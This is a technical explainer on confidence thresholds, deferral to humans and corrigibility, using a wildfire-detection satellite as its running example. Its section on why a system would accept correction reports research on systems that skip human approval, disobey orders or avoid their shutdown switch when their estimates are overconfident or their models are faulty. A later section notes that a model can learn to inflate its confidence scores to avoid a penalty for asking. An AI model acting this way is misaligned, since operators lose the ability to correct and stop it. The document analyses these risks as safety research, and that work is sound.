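*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that lets the cost of rejecting vary from case to case. If each minute of delay costs 0.1, a 40-minute wait costs 4 and a five-hour wait costs 30. The time of the next contact is known, so the satellite could work out a new threshold for every detection. Before a five-hour gap, it would send an alert with a 34 per cent chance of being false. That is the right choice if the costs are accurate, but many operators would want to check them first.

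### Adding a fallback

Now suppose the satellite can leave the hot patch for a second satellite to check on its next pass. This fallback has an expected loss of 6, including the damage from fires that spread in the meantime. Asking has an expected loss of 8, so the satellite should never ask. It should act alone only when 100 × (1 − p) is less than 6, or when p is above 0.94. In general, the threshold for p is 1 − m/L, where m is the lowest expected loss among the alternatives to acting.

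A fallback with a low penalty also keeps the satellite from acting on less confidence when the gap in contact is long. If the delay penalty rises to 30, the total penalty for asking is 34 but the penalty for the fallback is still 6, so the threshold for acting stays at 0.94 instead of dropping to 0.66. This holds only if the second satellite arrives as soon as before.

Operators who have never written down their costs can infer them from the thresholds they already use. With no fallback and the same asking costs, the satellite's original alert threshold of 0.95 implies that a false alert costs 250, because 0.97 − 5/250 = 0.95. The threshold of 0.80 for turning the camera implies that a wasted turn costs about 29. If the operators think a false alert is a thousand times as bad as a wasted turn, at least one of the thresholds is wrong.

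### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule gives the lowest average loss only if p is the true probability. In the earlier calibration example, the detector gave 400 images a mean score of 0.95 but was right on only 85 per cent of them. A satellite with a threshold of 0.92 would act alone on these images, with an average loss of 15 per image, compared with 8 for asking.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in a model's estimated probabilities make Chow's single threshold suboptimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, if "fire" predictions with a score of 0.92 are right 96 per cent of the time, but "no fire" predictions with the same score are right only 85 per cent of the time, no single threshold suits both. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from the model's actual results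 on labelled cases instead of trusting its scores.

Errors in the score matter only if they move a case across the threshold. If the threshold is between 0.90 and 0.94, reporting a true probability of 0.99 as 0.94 doesn't change the decision, but reporting 0.90 as 0.94 does. Engineers who can collect only a few labelled images should therefore choose ones that score near the threshold.

If nobody can agree on how to weigh errors against rejections, engineers can set a limit instead. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two common kinds. Engineers can cap the error rate and maximize coverage, or they can cap the share of rejected cases and maximize accuracy, which suits a team that can answer only so many questions a day.

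Unfamiliar input still needs a separate check, such as the distance in feature space described earlier. A check that works on the raw image can run before the main model, so the satellite doesn't use energy classifying images it will reject.

### Learning where the person is stronger

The formula so far uses one value of h for every case, but people are better at some cases than others. Suppose the fire model is right on 80 per cent of both gas flares and fires behind thin cloud. The operators have a map of drilling sites, so they are right about 99 per cent of the flares, but only 75 per cent of the cloudy scenes. With the rest of the formula unchanged, the threshold should be 0.94 for flares and 0.70 for cloudy scenes, so the satellite should ask about the flares and decide the cloudy scenes alone. If the two kinds are equally common, using the average h of 0.87 gives a threshold of 0.82,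 and the satellite would ask about both.

Learning to defer trains a model to make this distinction itself. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use examples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier that predicts the answer together with a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should decide. The pair's error count is hard to minimise directly, so they replaced it with a smoother function that has the same best solution.

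*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a network that has one output for each class and an extra output for "defer", and applies softmax to all of them together. The penalty for each training image is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax value, plus the negative logarithm of the "defer" value if the expert was right about that image. Training therefore raises the "defer" output on the kinds of image that the expert gets right.

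For a given image, the average penalty is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight. The weight of a class is its probability, and the weight of "defer" is the chance that the expert is right. Suppose the probability of "fire" is 0.80, the probability of "no fire" is 0.20, and the expert has a 0.95 chance of being right. The weights add up to 1.95, and dividing each by that total gives outputs of 0.41 for "fire", 0.10 for "no fire" and 0.49 for "defer". The system asks the expert because "defer" has the largest output. This happens whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

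This standard rule includes no penalty for asking the expert. To account for one, an edge system should subtract (c + d)/L from the expert's chance of being right before comparing it with the model's. In this example, a deduction of 0.05 leaves 0.90, so the satellite would still ask. It would act if the deduction were 0.20, which leaves 0.75.

The expert's accuracy can also change during a shift. Mou and colleagues let the rejector use the time and the expert's recent results. They tested it on small photographs in ten classes, with simulated experts whose accuracy was modelled on the records of three real annotators. For an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session, the joint accuracy of expert and model rose from 90.4 per cent with the standard method to 93.7 per cent. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers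 gave similar gains, though the smallest was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by no more than 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system receives it only on cases it defers. A system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert therefore can't tell whether the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

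### Passing hard cases to a larger model

The helper can also be a larger model on a nearby server or in a data centre. In hierarchical inference, the device runs a small model on every case and sends only those with low scores to the larger model. The same formula applies, with h as the larger model's accuracy and c and d covering the energy, data charges and delay of sending the case.

Al-Atat, Moothedath and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for Hierarchical Deep Learning Inference at the Network Edge*, built an image classifier of 0.45 megabytes, small enough for a microcontroller. It was right on 62.6 per cent of the same kind of small photographs, compared with 95 per cent for the larger model. They set the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for sending an image at a fixed fraction of that, and found that a threshold of 0.607 gave the lowest total penalty.

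The small model was right only about half the time at scores near the threshold of 0.6, so those scores were too high. Its chance of error on such an image is about 0.5, compared with 0.05 for the larger model. The threshold is therefore right if sending an image is about 0.45 times as bad as making an error. If sending is less of a burden than that, the threshold is too low and the device should send more images.

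The 95 per cent is also an average over all images, but the device sends only the hard ones. If the larger model is right on 80 per cent of those, h is 0.80 and the device should keep more cases than it would if h were 0.95. Engineers should measure h on the cases that the device passes on, whether the helper is a model or a person.

The small model can be very simple. Al-Atat and colleagues also studied vibration sensors on machine bearings. Each sensor takes 48,000 two-byte readings a second, which is 0.768 megabits per second, or 76.8 megabits per second for 100 sensors. A large network can tell normal running from nine kinds of fault with 99.6 per cent accuracy, but it is too big for the sensor. In the recordings that they plotted, the average of 4,096 readings stayed below 0.07 on healthy bearings and above it on faulty ones. A sensor could therefore send data only when the average exceeded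 0.07, which would save nearly all the bandwidth because bearings run normally for hundreds or thousands of hours. The researchers chose and checked the limit on the same recordings, so it may work less well on other machines.

Whether sending an image to the cloud saves time depends on the network. *Adaptive AI Task Partitioning and Safe Offloading in Heterogeneous Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) measured three image models on different hardware, without counting transmission. The largest, VGG16, took 667 milliseconds and 8.0 joules on the edge device, and 1.2 milliseconds and 0.04 joules in the cloud. A compact model, MobileNetV2, took 72 milliseconds on the device. If the network added 200 milliseconds, each image sent to VGG16 in the cloud would take about 201 milliseconds. Running MobileNetV2 on the device first and sending 30 per cent of the images to the cloud would take 132 milliseconds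 per image on average, though the images sent would take 273 milliseconds.

The best threshold may not be known before deployment. *Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge* (2023) describes ways for the device to learn it during use, and *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025) covers changes in the data and in the resources needed to send a case. In both, the device gets a second opinion on its answer only when it sends the case, so it must sometimes send one it could have decided itself. Mou and colleagues found the same feedback problem with tired experts.

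### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction can limit the error rate without accurate probabilities. It produces a set of answers, rather than one answer with a score, and the set contains the right answer at least a chosen share of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions (*Robots That Ask For Help*, 2023). If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks a person.

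In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and the probabilities of the letters A to E serve as scores. For a target of 85 per cent, the basic procedure is:

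1. Engineers collect 400 typical situations and label the correct option in each.
2. For each situation, they subtract the correct option's score from one. A large result means that the model gave the right answer a low score.
3. They sort the 400 results from smallest to largest and take number 341, which is 401 × 0.85 rounded up. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

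If the plastic bowl scores 0.48 and the metal one 0.39, both remain options and the robot asks which to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the scores were 0.91 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl would remain and the robot would act.

The method works because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. There is therefore at least a 341/401 (85 per cent) chance that its result is no larger than the 341st, in which case the correct option is kept. This holds regardless of how good the model's scores are.

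The 85 per cent is an average over many possible sets of 400 situations, so a single set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter cut-off, chosen so that 99 per cent of such sets would meet the target. With 400 situations, this requires calibrating for an error rate of about 11 per cent instead of 15.

Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each action affects what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues treated a whole task as one case and used the lowest score among its correct steps. If that score passes the cut-off, so do all the others, so the robot can apply the same cut-off at every step. The target then covers the whole task, whether or not errors at different steps are independent.

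### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, from most to least likely, until their scores add up to a chosen total. They tuned that total so that both methods chose correct plans equally often in simulation. The table shows results on real robots. The food-sorting robot performed 50 trials with each of these two methods. The last column gives the share of steps on which the food-sorting robot asked, and the share of tasks on which the kitchen robot did.

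| Robot and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing a correct plan and asked for help less often than the simpler method, but the food-sorting robot still needed help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. That may be acceptable when a person is standing beside the robot, but a satellite with a 40-minute contact gap could seldom get that help. The kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan it chose. The targets do not account for such failures, or for wrong answers from the person.

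With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, the planning success rate stayed at 87 per cent, but the rate of asking rose to 86 per cent. Poor scores thus led to more questions instead of more errors. With a fixed threshold from Chow's rule, the same scores would have led to worse decisions.

The target covers all tasks together, including those on which a person helps, so the error rate can be higher on tasks the system does alone. The kitchen robot acted alone on 33 per cent of tasks. The guarantee permits errors on 15 per cent of all tasks, and if these all occurred when the robot acted alone, up to 45 per cent of its unaided choices could be wrong. Operators should therefore measure the error rate on unaided choices separately.

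### When conditions change

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Ren and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from the same source. If engineers calibrate a fire detector on summer images and use it in winter, the correct answers may get lower scores. The set may then contain the right answer only 70 per cent of the time, and the procedure does not detect this.

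In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) review two earlier remedies. One gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If 10 per cent of the calibration images show night scenes but half the new ones do, each night image should count five times and each day image 0.56 times. To use this method, engineers need to know how the mix has changed, and it does not help if night scenes now look different.

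The other remedy adjusts the cut-off after each result. In the version by Gibbs and Candès (2021), a system with a target error rate of 10 per cent might lower the working error rate used to set the cut-off by 0.009 after each miss and raise it by 0.001 after each success. The two adjustments balance when one case in ten is a miss. This works even if conditions change in an unknown way, but it meets the target only on average over the long run, so errors can cluster just after a change. The system also needs feedback on whether each answer was right, which might reach a satellite only days later.

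*Careful Judge*, from October 2026, deals with a different change, in which the system learns from the answers people give. Each update alters the model, so an earlier calibration may no longer apply. The system also sends people mainly difficult cases, which are not typical of the cases it will handle next.

For a yes-or-no decision, the software first corrects the AI's probability using past differences between the AI's answers and people's. A correction at one road junction also affects similar junctions. To recalibrate, the software trains several versions of the correction, each without some of the human answers, and tests each version on the answers it left out, so it can use every answer for both learning and checking. It weights the answers to allow for how it selected them. Recalibration produces a confidence threshold, and a person decides if the corrected confidence is below it.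 The software also asks people about some other cases, chosen partly at random, because the answers help it learn.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, at any given time, the chance of a wrong final decision stays below the chosen limit. On videos of workplace hazards, with a limit of 5 per cent, *Careful Judge* sent 21.7 per cent of cases to a person. A method that calibrated the original AI but never learned from people's answers sent 57.1 per cent. On a hate-speech test with eight AI models, *Careful Judge* needed 49 to 66 per cent fewer questions than that method.

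As with KnowNo, the limit applies to all cases, including those that people decide, so up to 6.4 per cent of the AI's own decisions on the videos could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every case comes independently from the same source. *Careful Judge* can therefore adapt to a model that improves, but its proof does not cover a fire detector whose input changes from summer to winter. The proof also assumes that people are always right, and the experiments used labels from existing datasets in place of people's decisions.

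### The tiers of a charger agent

Many practical systems use fixed tiers of confidence instead of calculating a threshold for each decision. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) argue that the risk of an action and the model's uncertainty should both determine when a person steps in. In a drug factory, software could draft an incident summary on its own, but a person should approve a severity rating that triggers a report to the authorities. A person should also step in on a normally low-risk task if the model is very uncertain. The paper proposes this approach but reports no tests of it.

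Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, describes an agent that uses a language model with 14 billion parameters, running on a computer at the charging site, to diagnose faults and propose repairs. Its confidence score combines ten indicators. For example, a close match in the technical manuals or past success with the same repair raises the score, while an unfamiliar fault or a recent failed repair lowers it. Cherifi fitted the indicators' weights to 2,000 past actions with known outcomes and then applied temperature scaling.

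| Score | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Acts and records the action |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Acts and notifies an operator |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Recommends an action and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Passes the case to a person with the full context |
| Below 0.50 | Requires a human expert |

Some actions are off limits at any confidence score, including switching high-voltage contactors and changing emergency stops or grid protection relays. Others, such as ending a charging session, always need a person's confirmation.

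In a test on 18,000 labelled incidents, the agent resolved 78 per cent without help. Cherifi reports a false-positive rate of 3.8 per cent and an expected calibration error of 0.023. These are good results for a controlled test, but they do not justify the particular thresholds.

Cherifi describes a sound method, which is to choose the lowest threshold at which the failure rate of the actions above it stays within a limit. However, the paper does not report the failure rate in each tier. If the scores are calibrated, 10 to 15 per cent of the actions in the second tier fail, and the agent takes actions in this tier before anyone can object. The low average calibration error does not show whether the scores in that narrow range are accurate.

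The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold at which the agent may act on its own. It is 0.85 in the table but 0.90 in both the algorithm for the main repair loop and the analysis of the agent's failures, so it is unclear which threshold produced the 78 per cent. The error figures are hard to reconcile too. Cherifi attributes 5 per cent of the unresolved incidents to a wrong diagnosis or action, which is 1.1 per cent of all incidents, well below the reported false-positive rate.

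Without calibration, the agent resolved only 42.8 per cent of incidents alone at a threshold of 0.85. This comparison may overstate how much calibration matters, because temperature scaling doesn't change how a single score ranks incidents. If both versions used the same underlying score, a lower threshold on the uncalibrated one would have selected the same incidents. The drop would then show that 0.85 was the wrong threshold for those scores, rather than that the agent had become less able to tell good repairs from bad.

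The biggest gap is that the fixed tiers ignore costs. Cherifi gives human experts a false-positive rate of 6 per cent, which suggests an h of about 0.94. A threshold of 0.85 is then right if a wrong action costs about 11 times as much as asking, but that ratio varies widely between repairs. Suppose asking and waiting together cost 10. If a needless reset of a communication link costs 20, the agent should act above 0.44. If a wrong change to the charger's settings costs 500, it should act only above 0.92. The fixed tiers would make a driver wait for approval of a harmless reset, yet let the agent make a costly settings change at a confidence of 0.86.

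The score also takes account of whether an action affects safety-critical parts. Such an action may do more harm if it fails, but that doesn't make it more likely to fail. If this lowers the score for safety-critical repairs that succeed as often as others, it understates their chance of success. It would be clearer to keep the score as a probability and raise the threshold for dangerous actions.

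Cherifi, who designed the system and founded the company developing it, ran all the tests and calls for independent ones. Counting the actions and failures in each tier, for each type of repair, would show whether the thresholds are set correctly. The 18,000 labelled incidents should be enough for this count for the common repairs, but measuring the consequences of failures requires a field trial.

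## Why a system would accept correction

Engineers can program a charger agent to wait for approval. A more capable system that picks the action with the highest expected score might calculate that waiting lowers its score, and bypass the person who could stop it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change it. Some want this to follow from the system's uncertainty about what people want, and others want a fixed rule. The theory concerns idealised systems, and today's satellites do not reason about being switched off, but the same calculation shows when a system that relies on its own estimates will stop waiting for approval.

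### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Both aim for the best result for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth. Switching off is worth 0, and waiting does not lower the payoff.

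Suppose the wildfire satellite has definitely found a fire and could photograph it by giving up a scheduled image. With probability 0.8, the swap is worth 10 to the operators. Otherwise it is worth −20, because the scheduled image would show a flooded town and they need that image more. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the operators can answer immediately and never make mistakes, they allow only the good swaps, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

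Waiting helps because the veto depends on the swap's value. If a random fault blocked one swap in five instead, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

Real operators make mistakes. If they misjudge a share e of both good and bad swaps, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This is more than 4 as long as they err in fewer than a third of cases. The table shows how that error limit shrinks as the satellite becomes more certain.

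| Probability that the swap is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 1.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

When a system's confidence is 0.99, acting alone becomes the better choice once operators err 2 per cent of the time. When the system is completely certain, any operator error rate above zero is enough.

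The satellite uses its own estimate in this calculation, even when that estimate is wrong. If it computes 0.99 when the true probability is 0.8, it acts alone and earns 4 on average. Deferring to operators with a 2 per cent error rate would have raised that average to 7.76. High confidence makes the system less likely to defer even when the confidence is unwarranted, which is when deferring is most valuable.

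Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting beats the best alternative by σ²r − |μ|c, where r is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore gains from waiting only if it is uncertain and the person's decisions track the action's value. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool meets neither condition, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it should not offer the child an off switch.

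Making a robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait, but also makes it worse at choosing what to propose, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Obedience and missing information

A robot that learns what people want may do better by sometimes disobeying them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person values. It proves that the second robot does at least as well on average if it has a correct model of the person. That robot does strictly better if the person sometimes gives poor orders, but only by disobeying some orders.

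The advantage can disappear when the model is incomplete. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still outperformed one that always obeyed. If the satellite's model values images by fire and cloud cover but ignores floods, the satellite will treat an order to keep the flood image as an operator's mistake.

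Milli and colleagues proposed a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received. A robot with a complete model would nearly always have obeyed, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing, and the robot keeps obeying. They concluded that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

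In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that the errors that make a shutdown necessary can also remove a system's incentive to accept it. In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person giving orders knows which value is correct. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the system calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than the other games can earn.

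An off switch does not help if the system is free to ignore it. The system can infer from the order to shut down which of the two cases it is in, but the faulty system chooses the risky action in both. If programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down when it does something else. The payoff is then 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the other, an average of 0.9.

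A faulty system that can avoid the place where its shutdown switch works will do so. Carey considered giving the system extra reward to make up for what it loses by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the switch slightly reduced the system's reward, but failed when avoiding it increased the reward even slightly.

Carey also described a fault that the test by Milli and colleagues would miss. If the software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, its choices appear to match every order, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors.

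Carey's objection is serious for edge systems because their designers leave things out. Software that rejects an unexpected measurement as an error, as the Hakuto-R lander's did, could treat an unexpected order the same way.

### When the machine knows more

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In one example, an assistant has code meant to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

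| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So acting without permission can be the best policy even when the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

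If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that a side that knows everything the other knows can safely make all the decisions. A satellite should therefore send its evidence with its question, but a relay link that carries only a few words may not allow this.

An assistant can defer less when the user knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should ask about both types of code if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, but about only one type if the user knows the full number. The user can then infer the type from being asked, and a user with version 1.1 can safely approve.

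*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a system that learns people's values will shut down when it should. Two of them are that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what those people have observed. A satellite would rarely meet the second condition, because its operators have maps, news and messages from customers that it never receives.

### Deference or fixed limits

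The main argument for deference based on uncertainty is that it can cover situations nobody foresaw. The satellite does not need a rule about floods if its model allows for the possibility that the scheduled image matters more. It also has no reason to evade its operators, because it predicts that their answer will improve the result. But both benefits depend on the satellite's estimate of its own uncertainty, and small models can assign probabilities close to 1 to wrong answers.

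A fixed limit, such as "never drop a scheduled image without approval", applies at any level of confidence. In the swap example, suppose the satellite computes a probability of 0.99 and the operators err 2 per cent of the time. If the estimate is right, asking for approval loses only 0.002 on average. If the true probability is 0.8, asking gains 3.76. The limit is worth having even if only one such estimate in 1,800 is wrong by that much.

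This result changes quickly once waiting carries a penalty. If the penalty is 1 per question, the limit is worthwhile only when more than 27 per cent of the estimates are that badly wrong. Fixed limits are therefore easiest to justify for actions that can wait, or that could do much more damage than a lost image, and harder to justify for a car that must brake within a second.

A large penalty in the system's reward is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit, because a large enough reward for the task can outweigh the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no system that maximises a single total reward can meet all five criteria in one definition of corrigibility, across a class of tasks that let it shut down or tamper with its reward. The paper proposes ranking several separate rewards instead. The system considers the task only after the safety rewards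 have ruled out forbidden actions, so success at the task cannot compensate for breaking a limit. An error in the safety rewards could still let a forbidden action through, which is one reason to have a separate monitor enforce the most important limits.

Designers can use both approaches. Fixed limits suit the few actions whose failure would be intolerable, and uncertainty can govern the rest.

### Training that rewards guessing

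Training can make a system overconfident even if its designers want it to ask for help. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they listed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

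These scores affect which models developers prefer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

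A penalty for asking has a similar effect. If a right action scores 1, a wrong one −L and a question −k, acting has a higher expected score than asking when the probability of being right exceeds (L − k)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and no penalty for questions, this threshold is 0.75. It falls to 0.50 at k = 1 and to zero at k = 3. A penalty that matches the cost of an operator's time is reasonable, but a larger one teaches the system to act when it should ask. If a low confidence score triggers the question, the system can also learn to avoid the penalty by inflating the score without improving its answers.

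*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents ask for missing information when they need it. The researchers removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated person. On the database tasks, four leading models of early 2026 succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time with full information, but only 5 to 39 per cent of the time when they had to ask for the missing facts. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 per cent of the gaps. The researchers chose tasks that agents could almost never complete by guessing, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

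Trinh and colleagues scored agents on the share of gaps they asked about and the share of their questions that were relevant, so an agent could not score well by asking about everything. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score improved its questions and its success rate, including on the type of task left out of training.

### Scoring rules that reward abstaining

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which scores zero, only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70 per cent the average would be −0.2, so the model should abstain.

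Such a rule can make abstaining the better choice, but the model still has to estimate its chance of being right accurately and apply the rule. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

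Moon then tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for some edge devices. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording, and the threshold had little effect even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. An operator who saw only the 91 per cent rate could have wrongly concluded that the models were cautious.

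Training can make a model respond to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half abstain. The rewards are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9, but both pairs become −1 and +1. The division removes the size of the penalty, so the model cannot learn from it.

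He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the largest rewards to keep training stable. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still well short of the 90 per cent target.

Rewards for abstaining can also make a model abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training two small models on medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, the 4-billion-parameter model cut its wrong answers from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent and abstained on 41 per cent of questions. The same reward made the 2-billion-parameter model abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) reports that even fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for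 abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can make a model abstain too often early in training, and that the model does not recover.

Another approach is to train the model to report its confidence accurately and leave the decision to act or defer to other software. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a proper scoring rule to the usual reward for a correct answer, so overstating confidence does not increase the model's reward. Operators can change the threshold for deferring without retraining the model.

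This approach still depends on calibration. Moon applied an external threshold to the small models' recalibrated estimates of whether their answers were right. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5 when the calibration data came from the test questions, but it did worse than the instruction at 0.75 when the data came from different questions.

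## Writing down what the system may decide alone

A fixed limit is only useful if someone has written it down in terms that the machine can check. The wildfire satellite can follow an instruction not to turn its camera when the battery is below 60 per cent, but "avoid wasting power" is too vague for it to follow. Engineers collect such limits in a written envelope. Space missions since 1999 have set very different limits in theirs, and few have relied on confidence scores.

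### The parts of an envelope

An envelope states the conditions under which the system may act, the actions it may take, how large their effects may be and how reversible they must be, and how much energy, fuel or time it may use. It also states how long the permission lasts without contact, who may change the limits, and when the permission expires. The table fills in these parts for the wildfire satellite. The limits on turning the camera and both confidence thresholds come from the earlier examples, and the other values are invented.

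| Part of the envelope | Turning the camera | Sending a fire alert |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Battery above 60%; score of at least 0.80 in two frames | Score of at least 0.95 in two frames; site not on the list of known heat sources |
| Permitted action | One turn of up to 30 degrees, then back to the schedule | One message with place, time and score, to one fire service |
| Size and reversibility of effects | May replace a routine image, never one marked urgent | Only after a closer image, because a crew may leave before anyone can cancel |
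| Resource budget | Two turns an orbit, ten a day | Two alerts a day |
| Time since last contact | Up to 24 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| Who may change the limits | The operator on duty | Two operators, with the fire service's agreement |
| Expiry | 90 days after the last renewal | 30 days after the last renewal |

The satellite must be able to measure every condition on board. If a reading is missing, it should treat the condition as unmet. Otherwise a broken battery sensor would remove the battery limit.

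The budgets are needed because actions that are harmless one at a time can add up. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day, so a limit of two turns an orbit would still allow 30 turns a day, and a single gas flare could use many of them. The cap on alerts also protects the fire service if the confidence scores are wrong. With calibrated scores, no more than one alert in 20 should be false on average, or about 37 a year if the satellite sends two every day. If the scores are worthless, the cap still limits false alerts to 730 a year.

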